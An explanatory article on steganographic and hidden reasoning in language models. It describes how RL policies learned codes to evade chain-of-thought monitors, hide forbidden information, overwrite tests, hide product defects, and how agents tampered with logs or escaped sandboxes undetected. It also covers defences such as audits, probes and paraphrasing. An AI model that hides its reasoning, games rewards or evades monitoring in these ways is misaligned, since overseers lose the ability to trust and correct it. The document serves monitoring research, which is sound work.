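*Steganography* means hiding information inside something that looks ordinary, such as a letter or a photograph. Papers on language models use the word for several behaviours, some of which are much harder to learn than others. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes hidden messages, visible codes and hidden reasoning. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) also describes "internalized" reasoning, which the model does without writing it out.

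| Behaviour | What the text looks like | Does the model compute with the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden message | Ordinary | No, the text passes on something the model already knows |
| Visible code | Odd or illegible | Yes |
| Hidden reasoning | Ordinary, and apparently about something else | Yes |
| Unwritten reasoning | Anything, or nothing at all | No, the network computes without it |

Suppose a model has to add ten numbers while answering a question about gardening. If someone gives it the total and it encodes that total in the gardening answer, it has passed a hidden message. If it writes out each running total in invented symbols, it has used a visible code. To hide its reasoning in the text, the model would have to encode every running total in the gardening answer and read each one back to calculate the next. If the answer encodes no running totals and the model still gives the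 right total, it has done the addition without writing it down.

The two papers use "steganographic" differently. Skaf and colleagues apply it to any reasoning the model needs but a given monitor can't detect. This includes a visible code if the monitor is simple enough. Schulz and colleagues reserve it for text that looks innocuous.

Hidden reasoning matters most when a developer wants to draw conclusions from a clean chain of thought. If a model can't plan complicated sabotage without writing down the steps, and its chain of thought contains no such steps, then it probably isn't planning sabotage. Schulz and colleagues point out that this argument works only if the developer can rule out disguised steps. They know of no production model that has disguised its reasoning. Training may not have rewarded this enough, models may have too little control over their chains of thought, or the skill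 may be hard to learn.

### Hidden messages in maps and loan summaries

The best-known early case involved images. CycleGAN, an image generator from 2017, translates between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and street maps, with one network for each direction. Its training loss includes the term

$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert_1,$$

where $F$ turns a photograph $x$ into a map and $G$ turns the map back into a photograph. The term is small if the second photograph matches the first. Another network scores how realistic the map looks.

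Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler reported in 2017 that $G$ restored details of the photograph, such as dark spots on a roof, that a street map leaves out. $F$ had learned to encode these details in the map as a faint, high-frequency pattern, almost invisible to people, and $G$ had learned to decode it. Training rewarded both a realistic map and recovery of the photograph, and hiding the details in the map achieved both. Because the two networks trained together, they could develop the code together. A language model's chain of thought offers the same opportunity, since the same weights write the text and later read it.

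Farquhar's *Optimization around Control* describes a similar result in text, from work on a training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). In an early step, an agent summarized a loan application and was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. In a later step, it used the summary to decide on the loan. The experimenters arranged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted whether a loan would be profitable, while the other details predicted it only partly. They rewarded the agent for correct decisions and for not using or mentioning nationality.

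Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to use nationality and hide that it was doing so. Farquhar shows summaries of two loan applications that differed only in the applicant's nationality. One summary described the loan as small relative to the applicant's income, and the other as small relative to disposable income. The later step made different decisions on the two applications. Farquhar says even a human reviewer would find this hard to spot without seeing the summaries side by side.

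A developer can turn that comparison into a test by changing only the forbidden fact, here nationality, and generating a summary of each version of the application. One pair proves little, because two summaries of the same application would also differ in wording. With several hundred pairs, the developer could train a classifier on some of the summaries and test whether it predicts nationality from the rest. If it does better than chance, the summaries contain information about nationality, although the developer would still have to check that the later step uses it.

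Farquhar proposes to stop rewarding the summary step for the decision that follows it. The developer can then train the step against a monitor without teaching it to get useful information past that monitor. This is the reverse of reward targeting, which keeps the task reward for the reasoning and drops the penalty. The drawback is that an agent trained Farquhar's way doesn't learn to plan ahead, so the developer has to supply the foresight in some other way.

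### Penalties on words

The map and the summary each passed on a fact that the model already had. Skaf and colleagues wanted to know whether penalties on the chain of thought could also produce coded reasoning, in which the model computes with the disguised text. They rewarded a policy for the right answer and subtracted a penalty for certain strings in its reasoning:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - p_{\text{CoT}}.$$

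The researchers chose tasks where written reasoning helps a lot, and penalized the words that would normally carry the necessary information. The policy in the first two tasks was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Nobody prompted it to use a code.

In the first task, the policy multiplied two numbers. When the monitor penalized the asterisk, the policy learned to write "times". When the monitor penalized a short list that included "times", the policy used a different multiplication sign. The experimenters then penalized about 70 synonyms that another language model had suggested, and the policy switched to an unlisted character that looks almost like an asterisk.

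In the second task, the policy had to track a coin through a series of flips and was penalized for naming the sides. In the successful runs, it replaced "Heads" and "Tails" with single letters, which varied from run to run and had no connection in meaning to the words they replaced. In the multiplication task, the policy had always switched to something with the same meaning, probably because it already wrote such things occasionally, so training could reinforce them.

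### The prefill test

None of this would count as coded reasoning if the policy could have solved the problems without the text. To test whether it could, Skaf and colleagues wrote the beginning of the coin-flip reasoning themselves for 320 problems and let the policy continue, a technique called *prefilling*.

| Text placed at the start of the reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| A label for the first flip | 98% |
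| The label and one code letter | 56% |
| The label and the other code letter | 55% |

Guessing would give 50%. The label alone made no difference, so the drop came from the letters and not from the interruption.

Accuracy fell so far because a wrong state after the first flip inverts every later state, including the last. Each test put the same letter into every problem, so the letter was presumably wrong about half the time. If the policy was still right 98% of the time when the letter happened to be correct, an overall accuracy of about 55% means that it was right only about 13% of the time when the letter was wrong. It usually continued from the false state instead of working out the true one. The policy therefore relied on the letters to reach its answer, at least in the coin-flip task.

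### Why a string-matching monitor is a weak opponent

A monitor that only searches for listed strings misses any synonym that isn't on the list, and no list can include them all. A person or an LLM judge who saw "R" and "L" alternating in a problem about coin flips would probably guess what they meant. By Schulz and colleagues' definitions, the policy had at most learned a visible code, and the multiplication reasoning stayed fully legible.

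Skaf and colleagues had good reasons to use a list of banned strings as the monitor. A list leaves no doubt about whether the reasoning evaded the monitor, and the evasions were easy to interpret, which made the prefill test possible. The experiments show that banning words is a poor way to stop a behaviour, but they can't show how a policy would respond to a monitor that reads for meaning.

They also show that a code can spread beyond the words that were penalized. In a third task, the policy answered questions about what various characters believed and was penalized for using certain names. It learned to encode those names, and then also encoded names it had not seen in training. A developer who penalizes a few harmless words to improve presentation could in principle teach a habit that later conceals something more serious. Skaf and colleagues give this as a further reason to avoid such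 penalties. It also complicates the obvious fix of penalizing private codes, because that adds another training signal acting on the text the monitor reads.

### How hard hidden reasoning is to learn

Schulz and colleagues tested the harder case, where the model has to do the computation in text that looks innocent. They gave a model an ordinary request, the *cover task*, and a second problem to work on secretly in the same answer. The second problem was simple bookkeeping, such as keeping a running total. They switched off the chain of thought and looked for the hidden work in the answer itself, so that a failure would reflect the difficulty of the skill and not the model's limited control over its chain of thought.

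GPT-5-mini was the monitor and rated each answer's suspiciousness from 1 to 10. The experimenters also measured *encoding accuracy*, the share of intermediate results that they could recover from the text. They repeated the tests under two easier conditions. In the first, the model had to hide a message, but the prompt supplied the values. In the second, it wrote in a visible code, with no cover task and no need to look innocent.

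In the main reinforcement learning runs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B received a description of the code and was rewarded for encoding accurately, with the reward reduced when the monitor rated the text suspicious. The hidden problem had five steps, each with two possible values. The policy learned the visible code almost immediately and the hidden message within about a hundred training steps, both with nearly perfect accuracy. Accuracy on hidden reasoning was still 69% after 760 training steps, although the text looked entirely innocent by then.

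The 69% is close to what a model would score if it worked out two steps in its head and guessed the other three:

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 3 \times 0.5}{5} = 70\%.$$

The results for each position fit this explanation. The policy encoded the first value correctly but was near chance from the third onwards. It had learned to write down what it could already compute, which amounts to a hidden message. Letting the model invent its own code didn't help, as hidden reasoning then levelled off just above chance.

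The exception was a cover task based on the knapsack problem, which asks for the best set of items to pack under a weight limit. The model tries several packings and reports the best one. Its choice of which packings to try can encode information without affecting the quality of the answer. Encoding accuracy on a nine-step problem rose from chance to 100% in about twenty training steps, while the answers became less suspicious.

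| Method | Hidden message | Visible code | Hidden reasoning, ordinary cover | Hidden reasoning, knapsack cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples only | Several models succeeded | GPT-5.5 succeeded | No model succeeded | GPT-5.5 succeeded |
| Reinforcement learning | About 100 steps | Almost immediate | Stalled at 69% | About 20 steps |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 300 to 2,100 steps | Under 200 steps | 900 to 10,200 steps, or never | Much faster than with an ordinary cover |

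A model being fine-tuned does not have to discover the behaviour, because every training example contains it. Even so, models learned to hide reasoning in ordinary cover text in only 6 of 11 combinations of model and task. Where they succeeded, they needed between 2.4 and 20 times as much training as they did to learn to hide a message. Most of the failed runs had received about ten times the training needed to learn to hide a message.

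Schulz and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from how much the model has to do in one forward pass, the single run through the network that produces each token. It must decode the last value, compute the next, encode it, and write a sensible answer about something else. In the knapsack task, the words that carry the code don't have to serve any other purpose. They offer this as a hypothesis because they designed the experiments to measure the difficulty, not to explain it.

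### A larger model rewarded only for the answer

The knapsack run rewarded each correctly encoded value, which gave far more guidance than a policy would get by accident. A more realistic reward depends only on the final answer to the hidden problem and provides one bit per attempt. When Schulz and colleagues switched to this reward, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed at chance.

They then tried Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has about eleven times as many parameters. It reached 100% accuracy on the final answer by step 30. Encoding accuracy also rose to 100%, although nothing rewarded it, because recording the intermediate values helped the model get the answer right. Schulz and colleagues had described the code in the prompt, so the model adopted hidden reasoning but did not invent it. This is still the most worrying result in the paper, because it shows that the detailed reward isn't necessary and suggests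 that the smaller model's failure may be weak evidence about frontier models.

The paper's other results with frontier models came from prompting alone, the weakest of the three methods. When only some models succeeded in a setting, the more capable ones tended to be among them, as GPT-5.5 was in the knapsack test. A code as convenient as the knapsack one might also exist that works with any text, although Schulz and colleagues think this is unlikely. On the other hand, the experimenters asked for the behaviour, explained how to do it and chose hidden problems much simpler than planning an escape. Most of these features should make hidden reasoning easier to learn than in ordinary training.

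The models had very little room to hide reasoning in ordinary prose, but plenty in a repetitive task full of arbitrary choices. Real agents also make many arbitrary choices, such as how to name variables in code, and Schulz and colleagues suggest that monitors examine these choices with particular care.

### Problems that models solve without writing

A policy doesn't need to hide its reasoning in coded text if it can reason without writing anything down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why reasoning without text should be impossible on hard enough tasks. A language model has a fixed number of layers, and information moves through them in one direction for each token. The results from the last layers can reach the first layers only through the token that the model writes. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the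 text, which serves as working memory.

How long the series has to be depends on the model, and the limit is rising. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a summary of its tests on models before release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the Institute gave models maths problems and did not let them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems were, not how long the models took.

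Part of a model's ability to reason without written steps comes from general improvements. OpenAI found that this ability grows as the base model gets better at predicting text, before any reinforcement learning, and that some architecture changes also improve it. The ability will therefore grow even if a developer keeps every monitor out of the reward.

The other trend is models' growing control over what they write. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that such control was low across frontier models. In the Institute's later tests, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. Longer reasoning gives the monitor more chances to catch a slip. If a model had a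 5% chance of slipping in each 1,000 words (an invented figure), it would get through 30,000 words without a slip only about 21% of the time.

In the Institute's technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. A monitor that reads only an agent's actions is not an easy substitute for one that reads its reasoning. The Institute asked models to break out of a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while an actions-only monitor watched. In the most weakly defended sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly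 all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

### Why an ability is not evidence of its use

These tests measured what models can do under conditions set by the testers. In the maths test the model had no chance to write, and in the control test it was told explicitly what to omit. 凤凰网科技 notes that the Institute gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem silently may still write out its reasoning whenever it has the chance.

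The difference also matters for training, because training can't reinforce an ability that the policy never uses. However, a model that knows about the monitor could decide to use the ability even if training had never reinforced it.

Some evidence concerns behaviour rather than ability, and it is mixed. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they learned a monitor was watching. The monitor depends on that text, but writing less of it isn't necessarily concealment. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal workloads. In those cases the reasoning stayed transparent, and METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that the model had successfully manipulated its reasoning. The model therefore didn't hide its thinking in the misconduct that came to light, but any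 misconduct it hid well would be missing from the sample.

Test results may also be atypical, because a model that suspects it is being tested may reason more openly than it does elsewhere. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

Even if a model never works silently, the ability to do so changes what a developer can conclude from its written reasoning. When a model can't do a task without writing, clean reasoning is evidence that it isn't doing the task. Once it can, clean reasoning no longer provides that evidence. The jump from 6 to 40 minutes therefore means the argument no longer applies to tasks in that range, although nobody knows how minutes of competition maths translate into other tasks, such as planning a cyberattack.

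### Comparing with a no-reasoning baseline

The first check is to give the policy an empty chain of thought, require an immediate answer, and compare its accuracy with normal runs. Schulz and colleagues used this comparison to decide whether hidden text had helped a model reach its answer. In the 24-step knapsack test, GPT-5.5 got 92% of the hidden problems right with its coded answer and 46% without it. Guessing would get 50%, so the model must have used the text to do the computation. With ordinary covers, no model did better with hidden reasoning than without it.

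The baseline has to come from the trained policy, because training may have taught it to do more reasoning without writing it out. The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish a real gap from chance. With 200 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so a five-point gap could be due to chance.

The choice of task matters just as much, because some problems look as if they need step-by-step work but don't. A network can compute a running total by combining many of the numbers in parallel, so a correct total doesn't show that the model used its written reasoning. Schulz and colleagues therefore also used a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges them. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a model with a fixed number of layers can follow only a limited number of moves without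 writing out steps. The limit isn't known from theory, but a developer can find it by lengthening the game until accuracy without written reasoning falls to 20%, the level of guessing.

### Corrupting the reasoning

A second check changes one step of the written reasoning and lets the policy continue, as Skaf and colleagues did with their code letters. There are several possible results:

- The later steps follow the false value. The policy is using the text.
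- The later steps return to the true value. The policy worked it out some other way, or noticed the mistake and corrected it.
- The later steps match neither. The policy probably needed the text, and the change confused it.

Schulz and colleagues saw all three outcomes. Some models recomputed the true value in the first three or four positions, which is about as far as the unsuccessful models got without using the text. Beyond that, none of the successful models recovered the true value. Most carried the error forward, and two of the fine-tuned models produced values that fitted neither version. A developer should therefore put the error well into the reasoning, since a change to the first step may only show that the step was easy.

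The test puts the policy in a situation it would not produce on its own. It measures whether the policy follows the text or its internal computation when the two disagree, but the policy might rely on both when they agree. Schulz and colleagues call their results good evidence but not conclusive.

### Paraphrasing, and what it leaves in place

The third check tests whether the policy hides information in its wording. A second model paraphrases each reasoning step, and the policy continues from the paraphrase. If accuracy drops, the original wording probably carried information beyond its plain meaning. The developer should also run the same paraphraser on a model known not to hide its reasoning, because a careless paraphrase can lose ordinary information too.

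Paraphrasing can also serve as a defence. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt reported in 2023 that, under the right conditions, it limited the best codes they had built to at most 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text. That is very little in a short answer, but a 20,000-word chain of thought is roughly 120 kilobytes, so at the same rate it could hide up to 360 bits, or about 45 characters.

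A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it can't remove information encoded in the choice of what to say. A rewritten loan summary would still mention whichever of income or disposable income the policy chose, and a rewritten knapsack answer would still list the same packings. In these cases the developer can use paired inputs, as with the loan applications, or replace the policy's arbitrary choices with random ones and check whether it still gets the hidden answer.

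The checks are most useful in combination. The accuracies below are invented, for a task on which guessing gives 20%.

| Normal reasoning | No reasoning | Paraphrased reasoning | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | 78% | The policy needs the text and uses its plain meaning |
| 80% | 22% | 35% | The policy needs the text, and the wording carries hidden information |
| 80% | 77% | 79% | The policy can do the task without the text |

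In the first case, a monitor that reads for meaning can use the chain of thought, as long as tests on paired inputs find no information hidden in the choice of content. In the second, the developer should look for a code before trusting any verdict on the reasoning. In the third, an unsuspicious chain of thought provides almost no evidence about how the policy reached its answer.

These results apply only to the task that produced them. A policy may need pages of reasoning to follow a shell game but none to overwrite a test file, so the developer should also run the baseline on the misconduct. The developer can use the tasks reserved for proving misconduct without a monitor, with the reasoning switched off. If the policy cheats as often without its chain of thought, a monitor that reads the chain of thought can't be the main protection against that kind of cheating.

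## Detecting evasion during a run and repairing the policy or the monitor

During training, a developer can easily follow the *alarm rate*, the share of outputs that the monitor flags. If a share $b$ of the outputs is bad, the monitor's catch rate is $c$ and its false-alarm rate is $f$, then

$$\text{alarm rate} = bc + (1-b)f.$$

The alarm rate can fall by almost the same amount whether the policy has improved or has learned to evade the monitor. Suppose that 12% of outputs are bad, and the monitor catches 80% of them and flags 1% of the good ones, which gives an alarm rate of 10.5%. If training cuts the bad outputs to 1.2%, the alarm rate falls to 1.9%. If training leaves the bad outputs at 12% but cuts the catch rate to 8%, the alarm rate falls to 1.8%.

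Logging rewards, probabilities and gradients in more detail doesn't by itself reveal whether a verifier is accepting wrong outputs. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) compared a world in which every output the verifier accepts is correct with one in which some accepted outputs are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the policy goes through the same updates, with the same probabilities and gradients. They proved that any alarm calculated from these three quantities goes off equally often in both worlds.

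They also trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

The proof assumes that the developer knows nothing about correctness except the verifier's output. In practice, anyone who sees "{" submitted as a maths solution knows it is wrong. Logs can therefore show a developer where to look, but someone or something other than the verifier has to check the outputs.

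### How many outputs to audit

The most direct check is to take a random sample of the outputs that the monitor passed and grade them with a *gold check*, such as expert review or hidden tests. Suppose that 2% of the passed outputs are bad. The chance that a sample of $n$ contains at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.98^n.$$

If 2% of outputs are bad, reviewers who check a random sample have a 64% chance of noticing the problem with 50 outputs, 87% with 100 and 95% with 149. A 99% chance requires 228. If the reviewers recognize only four in five bad outputs, a 95% chance requires 186.

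Measuring the rate of evasion takes many more audits than noticing that it happens. If a developer finds three bad outputs among 149, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%. The developer would need to audit about 2,300 outputs from each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% between them.

The audits also have to be frequent. *Steering RL Training* describes a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite its tests, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments. The policy learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 steps in every observed run, so an audit every 100 steps could miss the whole change. Auditing 149 outputs every 20 steps would cover 2,980 of the 102,400 outputs in a 400-step run, or about 3%.

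A developer can reduce the auditing work by sampling more heavily where cheating is likely, such as on hard prompts. Suppose the hardest tenth of prompts produces all the bad outputs and a tenth of the outputs the monitor passes. The rate of bad outputs among those passed is then 20% for these prompts, ten times the overall rate, and auditing 14 of them gives a 95% chance of finding a bad one. The developer still needs to audit some outputs from other prompts, in case the guess is wrong.

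Random audits are impractical for very rare behaviour. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate how often such behaviour occurs with *importance sampling*, which generates a rare event more often than it naturally occurs and then corrects for the difference. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without reasoning, then had the copy write reasoning that might lead to an exploit. The original model continued from that reasoning. The standard form of this method weights each resulting exploit by the original model's probability of writing the reasoning, divided by the copy's probability of writing it. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, so a low estimate doesn't show that a model is safe.

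### The gap between proxy and gold scores

When the gold check is automatic, a developer can run it at every checkpoint and compare the result with the training reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses an exact verifier to score every output while a 4-billion-parameter policy trains against degraded versions of that verifier, so the gap between the reward and the exact score is visible at each step. Few tasks have an exact verifier, so most developers need an approximate gold score.

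In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. A language model, the verifier, rewarded each answer according to a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, three strong models from different companies checked the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as satisfied. The researchers then calculated the share that all three rejected, giving important criteria more weight.

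On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate health benchmark, the score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward was still at or near its highest value at the end, so this decline could not be detected from the training reward.

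The panel used the same list of criteria as the training verifier. Even with the better verifier, judges who had the list preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A gold score that includes the specification can therefore miss flaws in it.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign of when to stop that takes fewer resources to measure. They put the criteria in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the criteria. In all four main runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Because it measures how fully the policy has absorbed the criteria, it can't be used to judge whether the criteria are good.

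### Monitors kept out of training

A held-out monitor provides a further check if it uses evidence that training has not damaged. It isn't enough for it to work differently from the training monitor. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes a small detector that converts an agent's whole transcript into a list of numbers and classifies it. Its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random hack above a random honest transcript, was 0.947, where guessing would give 0.5. Removing the written reasoning from the transcripts lowered the AUC to 0.621. By writing less revealing reasoning, a policy could therefore weaken both this detector and an LLM judge that reads the chain of thought, even though the two work very differently.

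Activation probes may detect evasion better than text monitors. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a study from an ICML 2026 workshop, trained open models with one reward for completing the task and another for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. One environment used MBPP, a set of simple Python problems that the models could solve honestly. In the other, Largest Island, they could earn the reward only by cheating. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept cheating. Linear probes on the activations at the reasoning tokens still caught cheating at a high rate after the text monitor had failed.

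A high catch rate is useful only with a low false-alarm rate, since a probe that flags everything also catches every hack. Largest Island has no honest successful outputs on which to measure false alarms. The probes also faced an easier test than the text monitor, since the models were not rewarded for evading the probes. The study found that activations during the reasoning and during the answer became decoupled when a model cheated, so a probe that works on one part may not work on the other.

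*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that, in tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias, removing text that revealed the behaviour lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points. On models trained to sandbag without mentioning it, the AUC was 0.51, close to guessing, compared with 0.89 in tests that included the revealing text. A developer should therefore validate a probe on examples without such text, because a text monitor is likely to miss them.

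A held-out probe can also lose accuracy by accident, because the policy's internal representations drift during training. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found such drift during reinforcement learning even without a penalty from a detector. To check for it, a developer can regularly run the current policy over a fixed set of labelled responses and score its activations with the probe. The text is the same each time, so any change in the scores comes from a change in the policy's activations.

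*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) ran this test on 553 responses. When the monitor had affected only the reward, its frozen copy still flagged nearly all the hacks. When training instead used the monitor's score directly in the loss, allowing gradients to pass through the monitor, it raised no alarms on whole responses by step 720. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, however, reward penalties also lowered a probe's scores for the same text, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test can't show whether the policy has found a new kind of cheating that the probe never detected.

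### Sudden changes in the outputs

Length, variety and KL divergence cost almost nothing to track, but none of them measures whether an output is bad.

| Change | Evasion that can cause it | Harmless cause | Evasion that it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length jumps or drops | The policy writes only a reasoning opener | The policy learns to explain its work, or drops padding | Copied answers of the usual length |
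| Variety drops | One phrase passes on every prompt | The policy settles on a sound method | Cheating tailored to each problem |
| KL divergence jumps | A rare exploit becomes common | The policy learns a new skill quickly | An exploit that the starting policy already used often |

A developer should track each measure separately for easy and hard prompts. A sudden change is a good reason to audit immediately, even if the next audit is not due.

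Once gold checks have identified some hacks, the developer can also look for features that are becoming more common among them. Wong and colleagues had a language model compare responses and propose such features, then measured how often each appeared. The share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code was 5% in unmonitored runs and 29% when an LLM judge's penalty was part of the reward. The share with printed, labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. These features were only weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, so removing them from its input would probably not restore its accuracy.

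### Rewarding informative reasoning

If these checks show that the chain of thought no longer reveals misconduct, further training may make it informative again. Anwar and colleagues tried this on the coding policy whose reasoning had hidden nearly all of its hacks. Their method rewards *mutual information* between the reasoning and the output, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known.

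For each prompt $x$, the policy writes $n$ pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The reward for reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right],$$

where $|o_i|$ is the output's length. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other pieces of reasoning for the same prompt. Suppose there are eight samples, and the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.19, so the bracket is log(0.8/0.19), or about 1.45 nats. If the reasoning is a vague plan that fits every output equally well, the bracket is zero.

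The method also caps the highest rewards within each group, so the policy gains little from making clear reasoning even clearer, and training concentrates on the least informative examples.

This reward has an obvious loophole. The policy could start its reasoning with "First" when it is about to cheat and "To begin" when it isn't. The reasoning would then predict the output better, but a monitor that didn't know the code would learn nothing. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how much the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can differ from those that the starting policy would have written after the same reasoning. They measure the difference with the χ² divergence:

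$$D_{\chi^2} = \sum_o \frac{\pi(o \mid x,z)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x,z)} - 1.$$

Suppose the starting policy cheats 1% of the time after a particular piece of reasoning. If the trained policy gives that text a private meaning and cheats 90% of the time after it, the divergence is at least 80. The limit in the main coding experiment was 0.4. Choosing different reasoning doesn't add to the divergence, so the constraint pushes the policy to use words that already had the right meaning. The constraint can't remove a code that the starting policy was already using.

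This training computes the reward entirely from the policy's own probabilities, without using a monitor. The reward therefore contains no information about which hacks a particular monitor misses, and the monitor can still serve as a held-out check. The developer also doesn't need labelled examples of misconduct, which would be hard to collect for kinds that nobody has foreseen.

More information doesn't guarantee better monitoring. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, shows that mutual information between reasoning and output is necessary but not sufficient for the reasoning to help a monitor. For example, the reasoning might reveal every variable name in a program but not whether the program cheats. Even when the relevant information is present, a monitor may misinterpret the reasoning or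 fail to recognize the misconduct.

### What the training recovered

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on 192 held-out Python problems, with four answers per problem. A hack was a program that passed the visible tests but failed the full set. The monitor was a frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that received only the reasoning. The table gives averages over three to five runs, except for the starting policy, which is a single model.

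| Policy | Outputs that were hacks | Correct programs | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recovery | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual information with constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Mutual information without constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

In one problem, the program had to convert degrees to radians. The starting policy explained the general formula, then wrote code that returned stored answers for the two angles in the visible tests. One of the recovered policies wrote nearly the same code, but it stated in its reasoning that the code handled only those two cases, and the monitor flagged it.

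With the constrained method, the monitor still missed 62.6% of hacks. On these averages, undetected hacks made up about 17% of all outputs, down from 85%, and nearly one in five outputs that passed the monitor was a hack. Training without the constraint reduced undetected hacks further, to about 5% of outputs, but the policy solved far fewer problems and the monitor flagged a fifth of the policy's honest outputs. Results also varied widely across the three unconstrained runs.

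The length reward produced reasoning about as long as the constrained method did but barely improved the catch rate, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the result. The policy also hadn't just switched to hacks that were easier to catch. When Anwar and colleagues counted only the kind of hack the starting policy had favoured, the catch rate after recovery was 42.4%.

When given the recovered policies' reasoning, the starting policy wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% after its own reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new reasoning, which led to honest solutions that the starting policy could already write.

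The method also worked in a customer-support setting, where a model had learned to hide product defects and its reasons for doing so. The model denied the defect in 55.6% of relevant conversations before recovery and 24.5% afterwards, and the share of these denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

### Reasoning that training has compressed

Developers often reward short reasoning to save computation, but this can also remove steps that only a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty for 200 steps. An LLM judge rated how complete and readable the model's reasoning was from 0 to 4, and the training lowered the combined score by about 0.3 on hard science questions.

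Mutual-information training recovered 56.3% of this loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition maths problems, which were not in the training data, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the reduction. Rewarding longer reasoning was competitive with mutual-information training here, unlike in the coding experiment. So when the only problem is missing steps, a developer may get much of the benefit by relaxing the length penalty.

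None of these experiments shows whether the gains would persist after further training on task rewards or when a policy tries to evade the monitor. A developer who uses the method should repeat the checks after any later training.

### Choosing a repair

Once the developer finds evasion, the main options are to patch the flaw, harden the monitor, retrain the policy or return to an earlier checkpoint.

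**Patching the flaw** is the best option when the cause is clear and the developer can make the exploit impossible, for example by preventing the policy from overwriting its tests. Developers should first patch flaws that the policy can exploit on many prompts. A patch can fail if the policy soon starts exploiting another flaw, as happened within 20 steps in two of Lyu and colleagues' runs.

A patch can also come too late. Suppose that 99% of the policy's outputs use the exploit. After the patch, those outputs all fail, and only about 15% of groups of 16 outputs contain one that doesn't use the exploit. The other groups give GRPO no reward signal, so the policy may be very slow to relearn the task. In that case, the developer should resume training from an earlier checkpoint with the patch in place.

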